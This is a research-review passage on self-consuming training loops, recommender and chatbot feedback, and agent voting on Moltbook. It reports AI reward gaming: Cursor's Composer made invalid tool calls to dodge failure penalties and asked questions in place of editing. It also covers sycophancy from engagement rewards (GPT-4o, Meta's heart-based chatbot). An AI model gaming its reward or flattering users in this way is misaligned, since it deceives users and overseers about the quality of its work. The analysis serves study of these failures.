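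Results from experiments on language models are more encouraging, though they cover few rounds. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that performance held up over one to three rounds when synthetic text made up 10 to 20 percent of the mixture. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale pre-training on a mixture of natural text and reworded natural text did no harm, but that textbook-style text written from scratch by a model often did harm, even when most of the mixture was natural. Posts on an agent site are closer to text written from scratch, since agents mostly do not reword human text.

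Work from 2026 tends to raise the estimate of how much real data is needed. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of real data are not enough and that more is required than earlier studies implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a distribution staying stable when 90 percent of each round's data is fresh. A survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), calls collapse inevitable when no real data is added. A developer who adds a few agent posts to a large human corpus is therefore probably safe from collapse, but one who repeatedly fine-tunes on an agent site's archive alone is not.

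### Mixing compared with accumulating

The stable signal has a counterpart in language modelling. Hardt lets the reference data play that role. Let $P^*$ be the word probabilities in the reference data, $P_t$ those of the model after $t$ rounds, and $\lambda$ the share of each training set that the latest model wrote. With unlimited data and perfect training, each new model matches its training mixture exactly, so

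$$P_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)P^* + \lambda P_t \quad\text{and therefore}\quad P_t - P^* = \lambda^t\,(P_0 - P^*)$$

The initial error shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ in every round. It still disappears if the share of reference data declines over time, as long as the decline is slow enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the whole error, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on permanently leave half of it.

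Now suppose the developer keeps the data from every round. Each round adds $r$ units of real data and $g$ units of generated data to a pool, and the model trains on the whole pool. Hardt proved that the initial error shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-r/(r+g)}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds.

When 10 percent of the new data is real, training on a fresh mixture in each round reduces the error to $0.9^{22}$, or just under a tenth of its original size, after 22 rounds. With a growing pool, about three quarters of the error remains after 22 rounds, and reducing it to a tenth would take on the order of ten billion rounds, because the pool still contains everything that the early, worse models generated.

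This is compatible with the finding that accumulation prevents collapse, because the two analyses concern different errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started with real data, so their first model was good, and the danger came from noise that later rounds added. Hardt's assumption of unlimited data rules out such noise. In his setting, a model that trains only on its own output never changes, so the only problem is a bad starting point. Keeping old data therefore preserves the quality of the first dataset, good or bad. An archive that began with Moltbook's first weeks, when people posed as agents and popular posts reported work that nobody had checked, would preserve those flaws.

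### Selection without a reward model

None of these results involves votes. Curation means choosing some generated outputs for the next training set because someone or something preferred them, and its effects differ from those of plain copying. Image services already work this way. A Midjourney user gets four pictures for a prompt and asks for a larger version of one, and at least one public dataset contains only pictures that users enlarged.

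Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a model produces $K$ outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The chance of picking an output $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is its reward, or how much people like it. If the new model matches the picks exactly, its probability of producing $x$ is

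$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = K\,q_t(x)$$

where $q_t(x)$ is the chance that people pick $x$ when the other $K-1$ outputs are random draws from the same model. The factor $H_t(x)$ exceeds 1 for outputs that win more than their fair share of comparisons. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least a fixed multiple of its variance. The loop therefore keeps improving until all remaining outputs have the same reward, which is the highest that the first model could reach. Everything below that level disappears. Outputs that tie for the top survive in their original proportions, so some variety can remain if people are indifferent to it.

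When people choose from very many outputs, $t$ rounds of curation give the same model as one run of the usual reinforcement learning objective with a weight of $1/t$ on the penalty for drifting from the first model. A developer who filters by votes for ten releases has in effect cut that penalty to a tenth of what it was after one release. This can happen without anyone intending it or training a reward model.

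Experiments with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, agreed with the theory. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability of "airplane", the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. A second test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it saw. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more unequal. Agents that upvote confident posts could similarly shift a site's topics toward the subjects on which models sound most confident.

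### A 60 percent preference

Suppose the model writes in two styles, A and B, and voters choose A over B in 60 percent of pairs. Let $p$ be the share of posts in style A. If both posts in a pair have the same style, the winner has that style too. A mixed pair comes up with probability $2p(1-p)$, and A wins 60 percent of those, so the next share is

$$p^2 + 0.6 \times 2p(1-p) = p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

Starting from an even split, A has 55 percent of the posts after one round, 60 percent after two and 89 percent after ten. It passes 99 percent after 22 rounds. The voters' mild preference stays the same throughout, and the result is the same whether every voter slightly prefers A or 40 percent of them firmly prefer B. With very large choice sets instead of pairs, A passes 99 percent after 12 rounds. With pairs and a preference of 51 to 49, it takes almost 230 rounds.

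Reference data keep A from taking over completely. If 10 percent of every training set comes from outside and is evenly split between the styles, A settles at about 79 percent. With half from outside, it settles at 55 percent. Ferbach and colleagues proved a similar result for general rewards. A mixture of reference data and curated output still has a higher average reward than the reference data alone, and if the curated share is below $1/K$, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data. For a choice among four pictures, this guarantee requires more than 75 percent reference data. In their own test, two thirds real pictures was enough to keep the ten classes roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

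In the title of Ferbach and colleagues' paper, "optimize" refers to the preferences of whoever is choosing. Wei and Zhang (2025) study the case where some of the choices are noisy or malicious. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) summarize that work in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* as showing that adversarial curation can systematically pull a model away from what its real users want, and that real data make the loop more robust. The risk is greater where one person can register many voting accounts.

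### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues' own subject is a loop in which the voters change as well. People who read a lot of model-written text may come to like it, and their choices then shape the next model. To describe this, the researchers give each output a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as its topic or tone, and give the voters a taste $w$ over the same features. The reward of an output is the match between the two, $r(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x)$, and voters pick outputs with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r(x)}$. The number $\tau$ measures how decisive they are. With $\lambda$ again as the synthetic share, each round makes two updates:

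$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \lambda\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,w_t + \kappa\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

The first combines curation with reference data, and $H_t$ now depends on the current taste. The second moves the voters' taste at speed $\kappa$ toward $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$, the average features of the new model's outputs.

Without reference data, the loop can end with the model producing only one output, whichever it is, and the voters' taste matching it perfectly. Wei and colleagues proved that an output takes over if it already dominates and the voters' taste is close to it, which they call "winner lock-in". If two outputs have identical features, neither can lock in against the other, because the voters have no reason to prefer one. This suggests that on an agent site, a style or topic would lock in before any particular post did.

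With enough reference data there is only one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any starting point. But the proof requires roughly 95 percent reference data for voters as undecided as those in the 60/40 example. At $\tau = 5$, the value in the main experiments, the synthetic share would have to be below about one part in ten billion.

The experiments show that much less reference data can be enough in practice. Wei and colleagues started from a pretrained image generator and ran 20 rounds. In each round, it produced 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and simulated voters kept 5,000. When the voters initially preferred airplanes and all the data were synthetic, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the output to more than 95 percent. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90 percent real pictures in every round, both runs stayed close to an even mix of the ten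 classes. With half real pictures, airplanes levelled off at around 50 percent.

A second type of image generator shifted more slowly, with airplanes reaching 58 to 59 percent after ten rounds in three runs. The researchers also tried GPT-2 on news articles in four categories. When the initial preference was for sports and the training data was all synthetic, sports articles passed 90 percent of the output by the tenth round. GPT-2 followed the theory less closely than the image models. Its category shares fluctuated from round to round and were unequal even when it trained only on balanced real articles.

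These runs are better evidence for selection than for changing tastes. The voters started with a taste for only airplanes, or only cats, and that taste moved 1 percent of the way toward the model's output in each round. Voters with fixed tastes would have produced much the same result. When Wei and colleagues raised that rate to 30 percent, lock-in took longer, because the voters' taste first moved toward the balanced mix that the model was still producing. Airplanes then pulled ahead, and the voters' taste for them returned.

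### Several models on one site

An agent site also hosts models from many companies, and each may train on posts that the others wrote. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) works out which models in such a network collapse when they train on one another's output without selection. The paper counts a model as collapsed if its error is well above that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. It draws an arrow from one model to another whenever the second trains on the first one's output, and it treats natural data and models that are no longer updated as stable sources.

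A model collapses if none of its training data traces back, even indirectly, to a stable source, and so does every model that learns from it, directly or through others. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a model collapses even though part of its data comes from a stable source, because the rest comes from a model that trains only on itself. Another model in the same network trains on purely synthetic data but does not collapse, because its supplier learns only from stable sources. A careful developer on an agent site could therefore inherit a competitor's errors by training on the competitor's posts. But owners who never switch their agents to newer models would provide some stability. The theorem assumes that all the models are trained to learn the same thing, which is not the case for companies with different products.

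Selection complicates this further, since each company's users may want something different. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on real data, on each other's output and on the outputs that people preferred. If real data make up a large enough share of both training sets, the pair settles at a stable point. Adding curated data makes a single model better liked once it has settled. With two models, adding curated data for one can fail to make that model better liked, even when the same data would have helped it in isolation.

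Their explanation can be reduced to a small calculation. Two numbers describe each model, and the first model's users care only about the first number. The outputs they choose raise it but also lower the second number by the same amount. With the coefficients in the paper's own example, retraining would move away from the stable point, but a milder version does settle. Let the first model end each round at $\theta = \phi + c\,(1,-1)$, where $\phi$ is the other model's pair of numbers and $c$ is the amount of curation. Let the other model respond with

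$$\phi = \left(\frac{-\theta_1 + 3\theta_2}{7},\; \frac{3\theta_1 + 5\theta_2}{7}\right)$$

The two equations have the solution $\theta = c\,(-1,-5)$, so every unit of curation lowers the number that users wanted to raise. The drop in the second number passes to the other model, which turns it into a drop in the first number and passes that back. A user comparing two posts would see nothing wrong with the choice.

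In a larger simulation of this kind, with 24 numbers per model, curating the first model's data improved that model. When the two models were closely coupled, this curation also made the second model worse by the standards of its own users.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two image generators, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool colours. They raised the curated share of the first model's data from 50 to 60 percent and compared results once both models had settled. The first model's reward rose as long as no more than 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the other model. In a setting with a larger share, the same increase lowered the reward. When the two models were very closely linked, neither produced much that its users liked, and extra curation had little effect. Adding curated pictures also reduced the share of real data from 50 to 40 percent,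 which may account for part of the change.

A test with language models did not reproduce the backfiring. Two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one summarizing long articles and the other paraphrasing short texts, were each trained only on the other's data. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but each got better at applying its own skill to the other's kind of text. Zhang and colleagues take this as a warning about measurement, since models can influence each other considerably without changing their scores on the tests their developers watch.

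### When retraining replaces the voters

The curators in all these models are people, whose tastes stay the same or drift gradually. Agent voters change when their owners switch the model behind them. Between releases, their weights are fixed, and only their memory files can shift their votes. After a release, a large share of the voters may have new preferences within days. In Wei and colleagues' second equation, $\kappa$ would be near zero in most weeks but could jump to a half in the week after a release. A developer who tested the loop between releases might see no change in preferences.

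Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choice, but the theory treats each choice as an independent draw. If they all prefer style A in every mixed pair, A goes from 50 percent to over 99 percent in three rounds instead of 22.

The new taste need not match what the new model writes, either. Wei and colleagues' voters move toward the average of what they read, but a model may write in one style and vote for another. If agents do vote for the style they write in, the starting point can matter more than anyone's original preference. Suppose all voters switch to the newest model each round, and choose A over B with the same probability $p$ that the model writes in style A. The 60 percent in the earlier formula then becomes $p$, and the next share is

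$$p^2 + p \times 2p(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

An even split stays even, but any deviation from it grows by about half in each round. A model that happens to write 51 percent of its posts in style A passes 99 percent after 12 rounds, while one that starts at 49 percent ends up writing only in style B. Human voters with a 60 percent preference for A would have moved the second model back toward A, because their votes increase A's share from any starting point above zero.

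A mixed electorate falls in between. If half the voters keep a fixed 60 percent preference for A and the other half always run the newest model, A wins only if its initial share is above 40 percent. Below that, A loses because the copies of the model outvote the independent half.

Reference data still help when the voters are all copies, but a small amount no longer stops the outcome from depending on the starting point. If the reference data are evenly split between A and B and make up more than a third of each training set, the loop returns to an even split from any starting point. If they make up only 10 percent, the loop ends at 94 percent A or 94 percent B, depending on which one the first model slightly favored.

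## Deployed precedents: recommender systems and chatbots trained on user reactions

Several companies already run feedback loops of this kind, with people rather than agents supplying the feedback. Recommender systems, which select the videos, songs or posts someone sees next, have learned from reactions to their own selections for about two decades, and some chatbots now learn from reactions to their replies. Simulations of recommenders tend to predict that choices will narrow, while field experiments have found narrowing on some measures and broadening on others. The clearest failures come from chatbots whose makers rewarded them for pleasing people.

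### What a click record contains

A click, like the watch time in Hardt's example, depends on both a person's taste and how prominently the system displayed the item. A platform that treats clicks as a measure of taste alone will therefore rank the items it already displays prominently even higher.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) named the problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. In their simulation, a user looks at a ranked list and picks the item with the highest value of $n^{-0.8}P$, where $n$ is the item's position and $P$ is how much the user expects to like it. An item in tenth place has to appeal 6.3 times as much as the one in first place to get the click. Anyone who later analyzes the clicks without the positions can't see that disadvantage.

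"How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility" simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items in every round. Training each recommender only once made similar users' choices slightly more alike than under a perfect recommender, but the effect soon faded. With retraining in every round, the excess similarity kept growing for every method except random ranking, and users didn't like what they chose correspondingly more. The users who lost the most satisfaction were generally those whose choices had become most like those of users with similar tastes.

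Ordinary testing would miss the problem, because test clicks from the same platform favour whichever new recommender most resembles the old one. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the clicks to correct for exposure made users better off and their choices less alike.

Users' tastes can also change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a user's interest in an item rises a little with each click and falls each time the user ignores it. Under this assumption, interest in any item the system keeps showing indefinitely drifts to an extreme. The most accurate recommenders in the study caused the fastest drift because they kept showing users what they already liked, while random recommendations caused it slowly. Exploration, which means deliberately showing items the system is uncertain about, usually slowed the drift but could speed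 it up by finding the items that were most self-reinforcing.

As a remedy, they propose that the pool of items grow at least in proportion to time, so that the system never has to show any one item an unlimited number of times. A busy forum may not meet this condition even though new posts arrive constantly, because an item in this analysis can also be a whole category, and topics and styles multiply more slowly than posts.

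Both results are old and depend heavily on assumptions about users, but newer simulation work points the same way. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates repeated feedback on real-world datasets. In its simulations, the variety of each person's consumption fell over time with every recommender and dataset. How widely people adopted the recommendations mainly changed the level of variety and had little effect on the downward trend.

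### What happened to real users

On real platforms, personalized recommendations can narrow the range each person consumes while increasing variety across all users, because different people consume different things. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomized experiment on Spotify in which personalized podcast recommendations reduced the diversity of the average listener's podcasts by 11.51 percent but increased diversity across all listeners together by 5.96 percent.

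The largest recent experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), covered 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The improvements increased total viewing and moved it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. The most obscure titles hardly gained.

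Their explanation is that a recommender suggests hits when it can't tell what someone would like. It already matches popular titles to viewers well because those titles generate plenty of data. A better algorithm can identify the audience for a moderately popular title from fewer viewings, but obscure titles still produce too little data and have too few potential fans. An earlier statistical model of Netflix viewing is consistent with this explanation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses that model to estimate that engagement would fall by 4 percent if Netflix replaced its current system with matrix factorization, an older technique, and by 12 percent if it used a popularity ranking instead. Either change would also make viewing less diverse.

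This is good evidence that learning from reactions need not concentrate attention on a few winners. It is weaker evidence about closed loops, because the experiment compared better algorithms with older ones, and both groups used a system that had already learned from years of viewing. Netflix also tested each improvement separately. All the researchers worked for the company.

A sleep campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows the feedback loop in more detail. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the campaign, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. For a week in 2022, the platform gave these videos a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once they had been shown one of the videos.

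In a sample of 200,000 people, those in the treatment group used the app 14.75 percent *more* late at night during the campaign, and 2.18 percent more overall. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. Because it seldom showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the error. The campaign forced it to show a few, people watched them, and it later recommended more.

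Random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute, but the explanation is inferred from what the platform showed people afterwards. The effect is also surprisingly large. About 18 percent of the treatment group and 2 percent of the control group received a reminder video. If the whole increase came from those extra recipients, each one's late-night use rose by about nine tenths of the average user's, though the rise is smaller relative to their own usual use because people awake at that hour start from a higher level.

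If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender had settled at a point that its routine data could not correct. This would be a practical case of the missing-data problem that limits Hardt's convergence result. A developer who harvests reward signals from an agent site might have to promote some buried posts at random to find out what voters think of them.

### Engagement and what people say they want

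Even a record free of exposure bias would measure only what people react to. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this with what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all of them in random order.

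The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24) than those in the chronological feed. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked selection very slightly higher overall (0.06) but rated its political tweets lower (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so the ranking did reflect something real about its users, but for political tweets it conflicted with what they said they wanted.

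Using stated preferences as the signal introduced a different bias. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's feed from the tweets that user had rated highest, and the new feeds were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same.

The study compared feeds at one point in time, so it can't show whether repeated training widened the gap between them. It may also understate the long-run effect of the ranking. If Twitter users had already learned to write what the algorithm favoured, the chronological feed would have contained more of it too.

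### Chatbots rewarded for engagement

Recommender users react to things that other people made, but a chatbot writes what its users react to, so a reward for engagement can change what it writes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers trained a reward model on signs of engagement in past conversations. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent.

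In a 30-day test, a reward model that predicted whether the user would keep talking lengthened conversations by 23.6 percent and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1 percent. One that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another lengthened conversations by only 3.6 percent but raised retention by 24.7 percent. A developer choosing between them by conversation length would have picked the one that retained fewer users. Neither conversation length nor retention measures whether the conversations were good for people.

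Chai's experiment did not change the chatbot's weights. Irvine and colleagues planned, in later work, to retrain both models in turn on new conversations, which would have closed the loop.

Meta, which now owns Moltbook, has used user reactions to update a chatbot's weights. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict the heart, or "Love" reaction, that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues added this reward model to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7 percent more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28 percent more.

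Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. It was still a narrow guide to quality, and Han and colleagues warn that it mostly captures a positive tone. They write in their introduction that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but in their own comparison both scores fell, and helpfulness fell further when hearts had more weight. People rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request, so the reward model also marked down justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

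When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they finish a friendly conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with goodbyes, and training then rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye. Click data has the same problem, because reactions partly reflect the circumstances in which people give them. Votes on an agent site would also reflect circumstances, such as a thread's age or a well-known author.

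### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the handling of memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment. Its account includes no experiment that isolates the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

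Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small live trial also went well. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test and trial results and released it.

The live trial could hardly have caught the problem, because thumbs ratings were one of its measures and a model trained to win approval will do well on those. The expert testers were the only check in this case that worked without relying on user ratings.

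OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and watched early use for two days. Late on Sunday the 27th it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the live trial looks good.

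### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how people's ratings can have this effect. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training on preferences.) They start from the reinforcement learning objective given in the first section, whose ideal solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

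where $\beta$ is again the weight on the drift penalty. Training makes an answer more common the higher its reward, and a smaller penalty exaggerates the difference.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the model has only two possible answers, one that agrees and one that corrects the user. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, a standard reward model scores it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With this same mild preference, a model that used to agree 20 percent of the time will agree 27 percent of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 94 percent of the time if $\beta = 0.1$.

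Shapira and colleagues proved that, with many possible answers, the average log-odds of raters preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one, across all such pairs, determines whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic. How often agreement wins is not enough to settle this. The proof assumes light training and a reward model that can fit the raters' preferences exactly. If agreement wins by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but loses by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and training makes the model less sycophantic. A few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can therefore outweigh a general liking for agreement. The increase in sycophancy also disappears when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training then has little agreement to amplify.

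To see how common the problem is, the researchers used a set of factual questions that each included a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more frequent as the number of candidates grew, while on the others it made agreement rarer. The same reward can therefore make a model more honest on most questions but less honest on a large minority, and an average over all questions could hide that.

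Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, as ChatGPT's users do, because that person is likely to share the mistake. On an agent site, most of the voters on a reply did not write the post it answers, which might reduce the bias. But if the voters run on related models, they may all share the author's mistake.

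### A model retrained every five hours

The closest precedent for a fast loop comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Daily Dose of DS, a tutorial site, dates the method's announcement to March 2026.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' work with the current version. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. The 22 rounds that Hardt's formula required when votes were 10 percent quality would therefore take less than five days, and a harmful trend could also continue through 22 rounds in that time.

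Cursor reports modest gains for Composer 1.5 in live comparisons. The agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. The company gives no margins of error, and these figures do not measure the effects of months of retraining.

Cursor also reports two ways in which Composer gained reward without doing better work. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

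The other exploit was harder to recognize because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so a risky edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question could not. Composer started to ask questions instead of editing. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but the incentive to ask them never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

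Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are trying to get something done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Both exploits arose where the reward failed to do that. In at least the second case, Cursor's monitoring revealed the problem, and someone there had to know that a falling edit rate was a bad sign. The equivalent warning sign for "rich discussion" is less obvious.

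### What human voters contribute

All of these voters were people, so we can infer only a limited amount from them about an agent site. People bring information that no version of the model produced. If Luo and colleagues are right, the Chinese viewers liked celebrity videos before the recommender had evidence of it. Programmers who keep or delete Composer's edits can run the code first, so their reactions partly reflect an external check. In Hardt's terms, these human reactions contain a stable signal, even where it is mixed with a taste for flattery or outrage.

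Human weaknesses are also part of the problem, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, which need not inherit those weaknesses. Agents' votes are a doubtful substitute for such feedback. An agent that upvotes a post isn't necessarily applying any rule, and its model has probably already been trained on human preferences, so it may have inherited the same weaknesses.

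People also differ in their tastes, and the Netflix result depends on that. If everyone had the same favourites, a better recommender would be unlikely to steer viewers away from the biggest hits. Agents that share a model differ mainly in their personas and memories, so better predictions of their votes might concentrate attention instead of spreading it out, as better predictions of human tastes did.

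People can leave a platform, and retention, though a crude measure, reflects that decision, which hurts the platform. An OpenClaw agent, by contrast, returns at its next heartbeat regardless of what it read on its last visit. Withdrawing a model would also be harder. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a developer who pulled a model from an agent site would leave behind its posts, its votes and anything other agents had saved to memory.

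## Observed agent sites: what votes and comments measure

Retraining on an agent site's votes can help only if the votes contain information that did not come from an earlier model. Moltbook is the obvious site to check because outsiders can download its posts, comments and vote counts. Several groups did so in 2026, mostly for the site's first weeks. None compared the votes with an independent check of whether posts were correct or useful, so the evidence about quality is indirect.

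### Many comments and few votes

For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from January 27 to March 9. They found that 97.3 percent of the comments and 53.9 percent of the posts had no upvotes. Posts received almost 3.2 million upvotes but only about 19,000 downvotes. A developer would therefore have almost no record of what agents dislike, since a post without votes may be bad or may have gone unseen.

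The ten accounts that wrote the most toxic, manipulative or malicious text received 368 upvotes for every downvote. This ratio falls between the site-wide ratios of 163 for posts and 785 for comments, so the votes on these accounts' text were neither unusually favorable nor unusually unfavorable.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the shortage of votes to Moltbook's instructions. At each heartbeat, an agent fetches a checklist from the site and works through it. Until about March 1, the checklist had steps for browsing, commenting and posting, but not for voting. The advice to upvote good posts was in a separate reference file. The most extreme case was a post with 99,463 comments, by the site's own count, and two upvotes.

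This explanation is plausible, but the test gave it little support. The new checklist told agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". In the few days of data that followed, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, while the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent. If the missing step had been the main obstacle, voting should have risen much more.

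Other edits to the instructions had large effects. On February 5, Moltbook changed the interval between visits from a few hours to 30 minutes. Posts multiplied, and the share that received any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 percent. Judged by comments, quality would have appeared to collapse that week, although Moltbook had changed only one line in the text file of instructions.

Posts that received comments got their first one after a median of 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues take this as a sign of automatic responses without real reading, but careful readers would also produce fast first comments. A language model can read a post and answer it in seconds, and the site had about 15,000 active agents a day in early February. If each of them visited every half hour at a random moment, about 500 would arrive every minute. The content of the comments is better evidence of inattention, because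 a classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection to the preceding message in 64.6 percent of cases.

An author's karma best predicted whether a post got any response, followed by the author's number of followers and the post's length. Posts that got a response averaged 147 words, while ignored posts averaged 34. The karma result is partly circular, because karma recorded after the votes have come in includes the votes it is supposed to predict.

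The effect of length may contain some real information. The largest community held 63.4 percent of all posts, and 64.1 percent of its posts were automated ones that "mint" a cryptocurrency token, each a short line of code. So about two in five of all posts were minting spam. If agents mostly ignored these posts, some of the length effect comes from agents skipping spam, which is useful, but a simple filter would do it at least as well.

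The number of upvotes a post received had almost no correlation with its length (0.063) and a moderate correlation with its number of comments (0.317). Length and the presence of links, the features Zerhoudi and colleagues tested, are poor measures of quality, so these results don't support their conclusion that votes "carry no signal". *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) did find that philosophical posts got 1.58 times as many upvotes as others when the number of comments was held constant, and that no other topic had a clear advantage.

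Voters also seem to have favoured what the site recommended. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied 91,792 posts from Moltbook's launch to early February. Posts that followed suggestions in the site's instructions, such as describing how the agent had helped its human, averaged 72.9 upvotes, compared with 17.5 for the rest. The two groups had equal numbers of comments.

Those averages are far above the 2.4 upvotes per post that Zerhoudi and colleagues found over 40 days. The posts Li collected had about 1.77 million upvotes in total. If both crawls recorded votes in the same way, that is 56 percent of all the upvotes in Zerhoudi and colleagues' dataset, which has 14 times as many posts. A developer who kept only the most upvoted posts would therefore get a disproportionate number from the site's first days, when it had few safeguards against people posing as agents.

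### Regularities shared with human sites

The longest record of Moltbook, in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, runs to October 6, 2026. By then, the number of agents active in a week had fallen by more than a factor of ten from its launch peak of about 124,000, though they still wrote about 10,000 posts a day. Voting on posts may have become more common. Of roughly 750,000 posts tracked for three days, only 18 percent had no upvotes, compared with the earlier figure of 53.9 percent, but the difference could partly reflect which posts each crawler caught.

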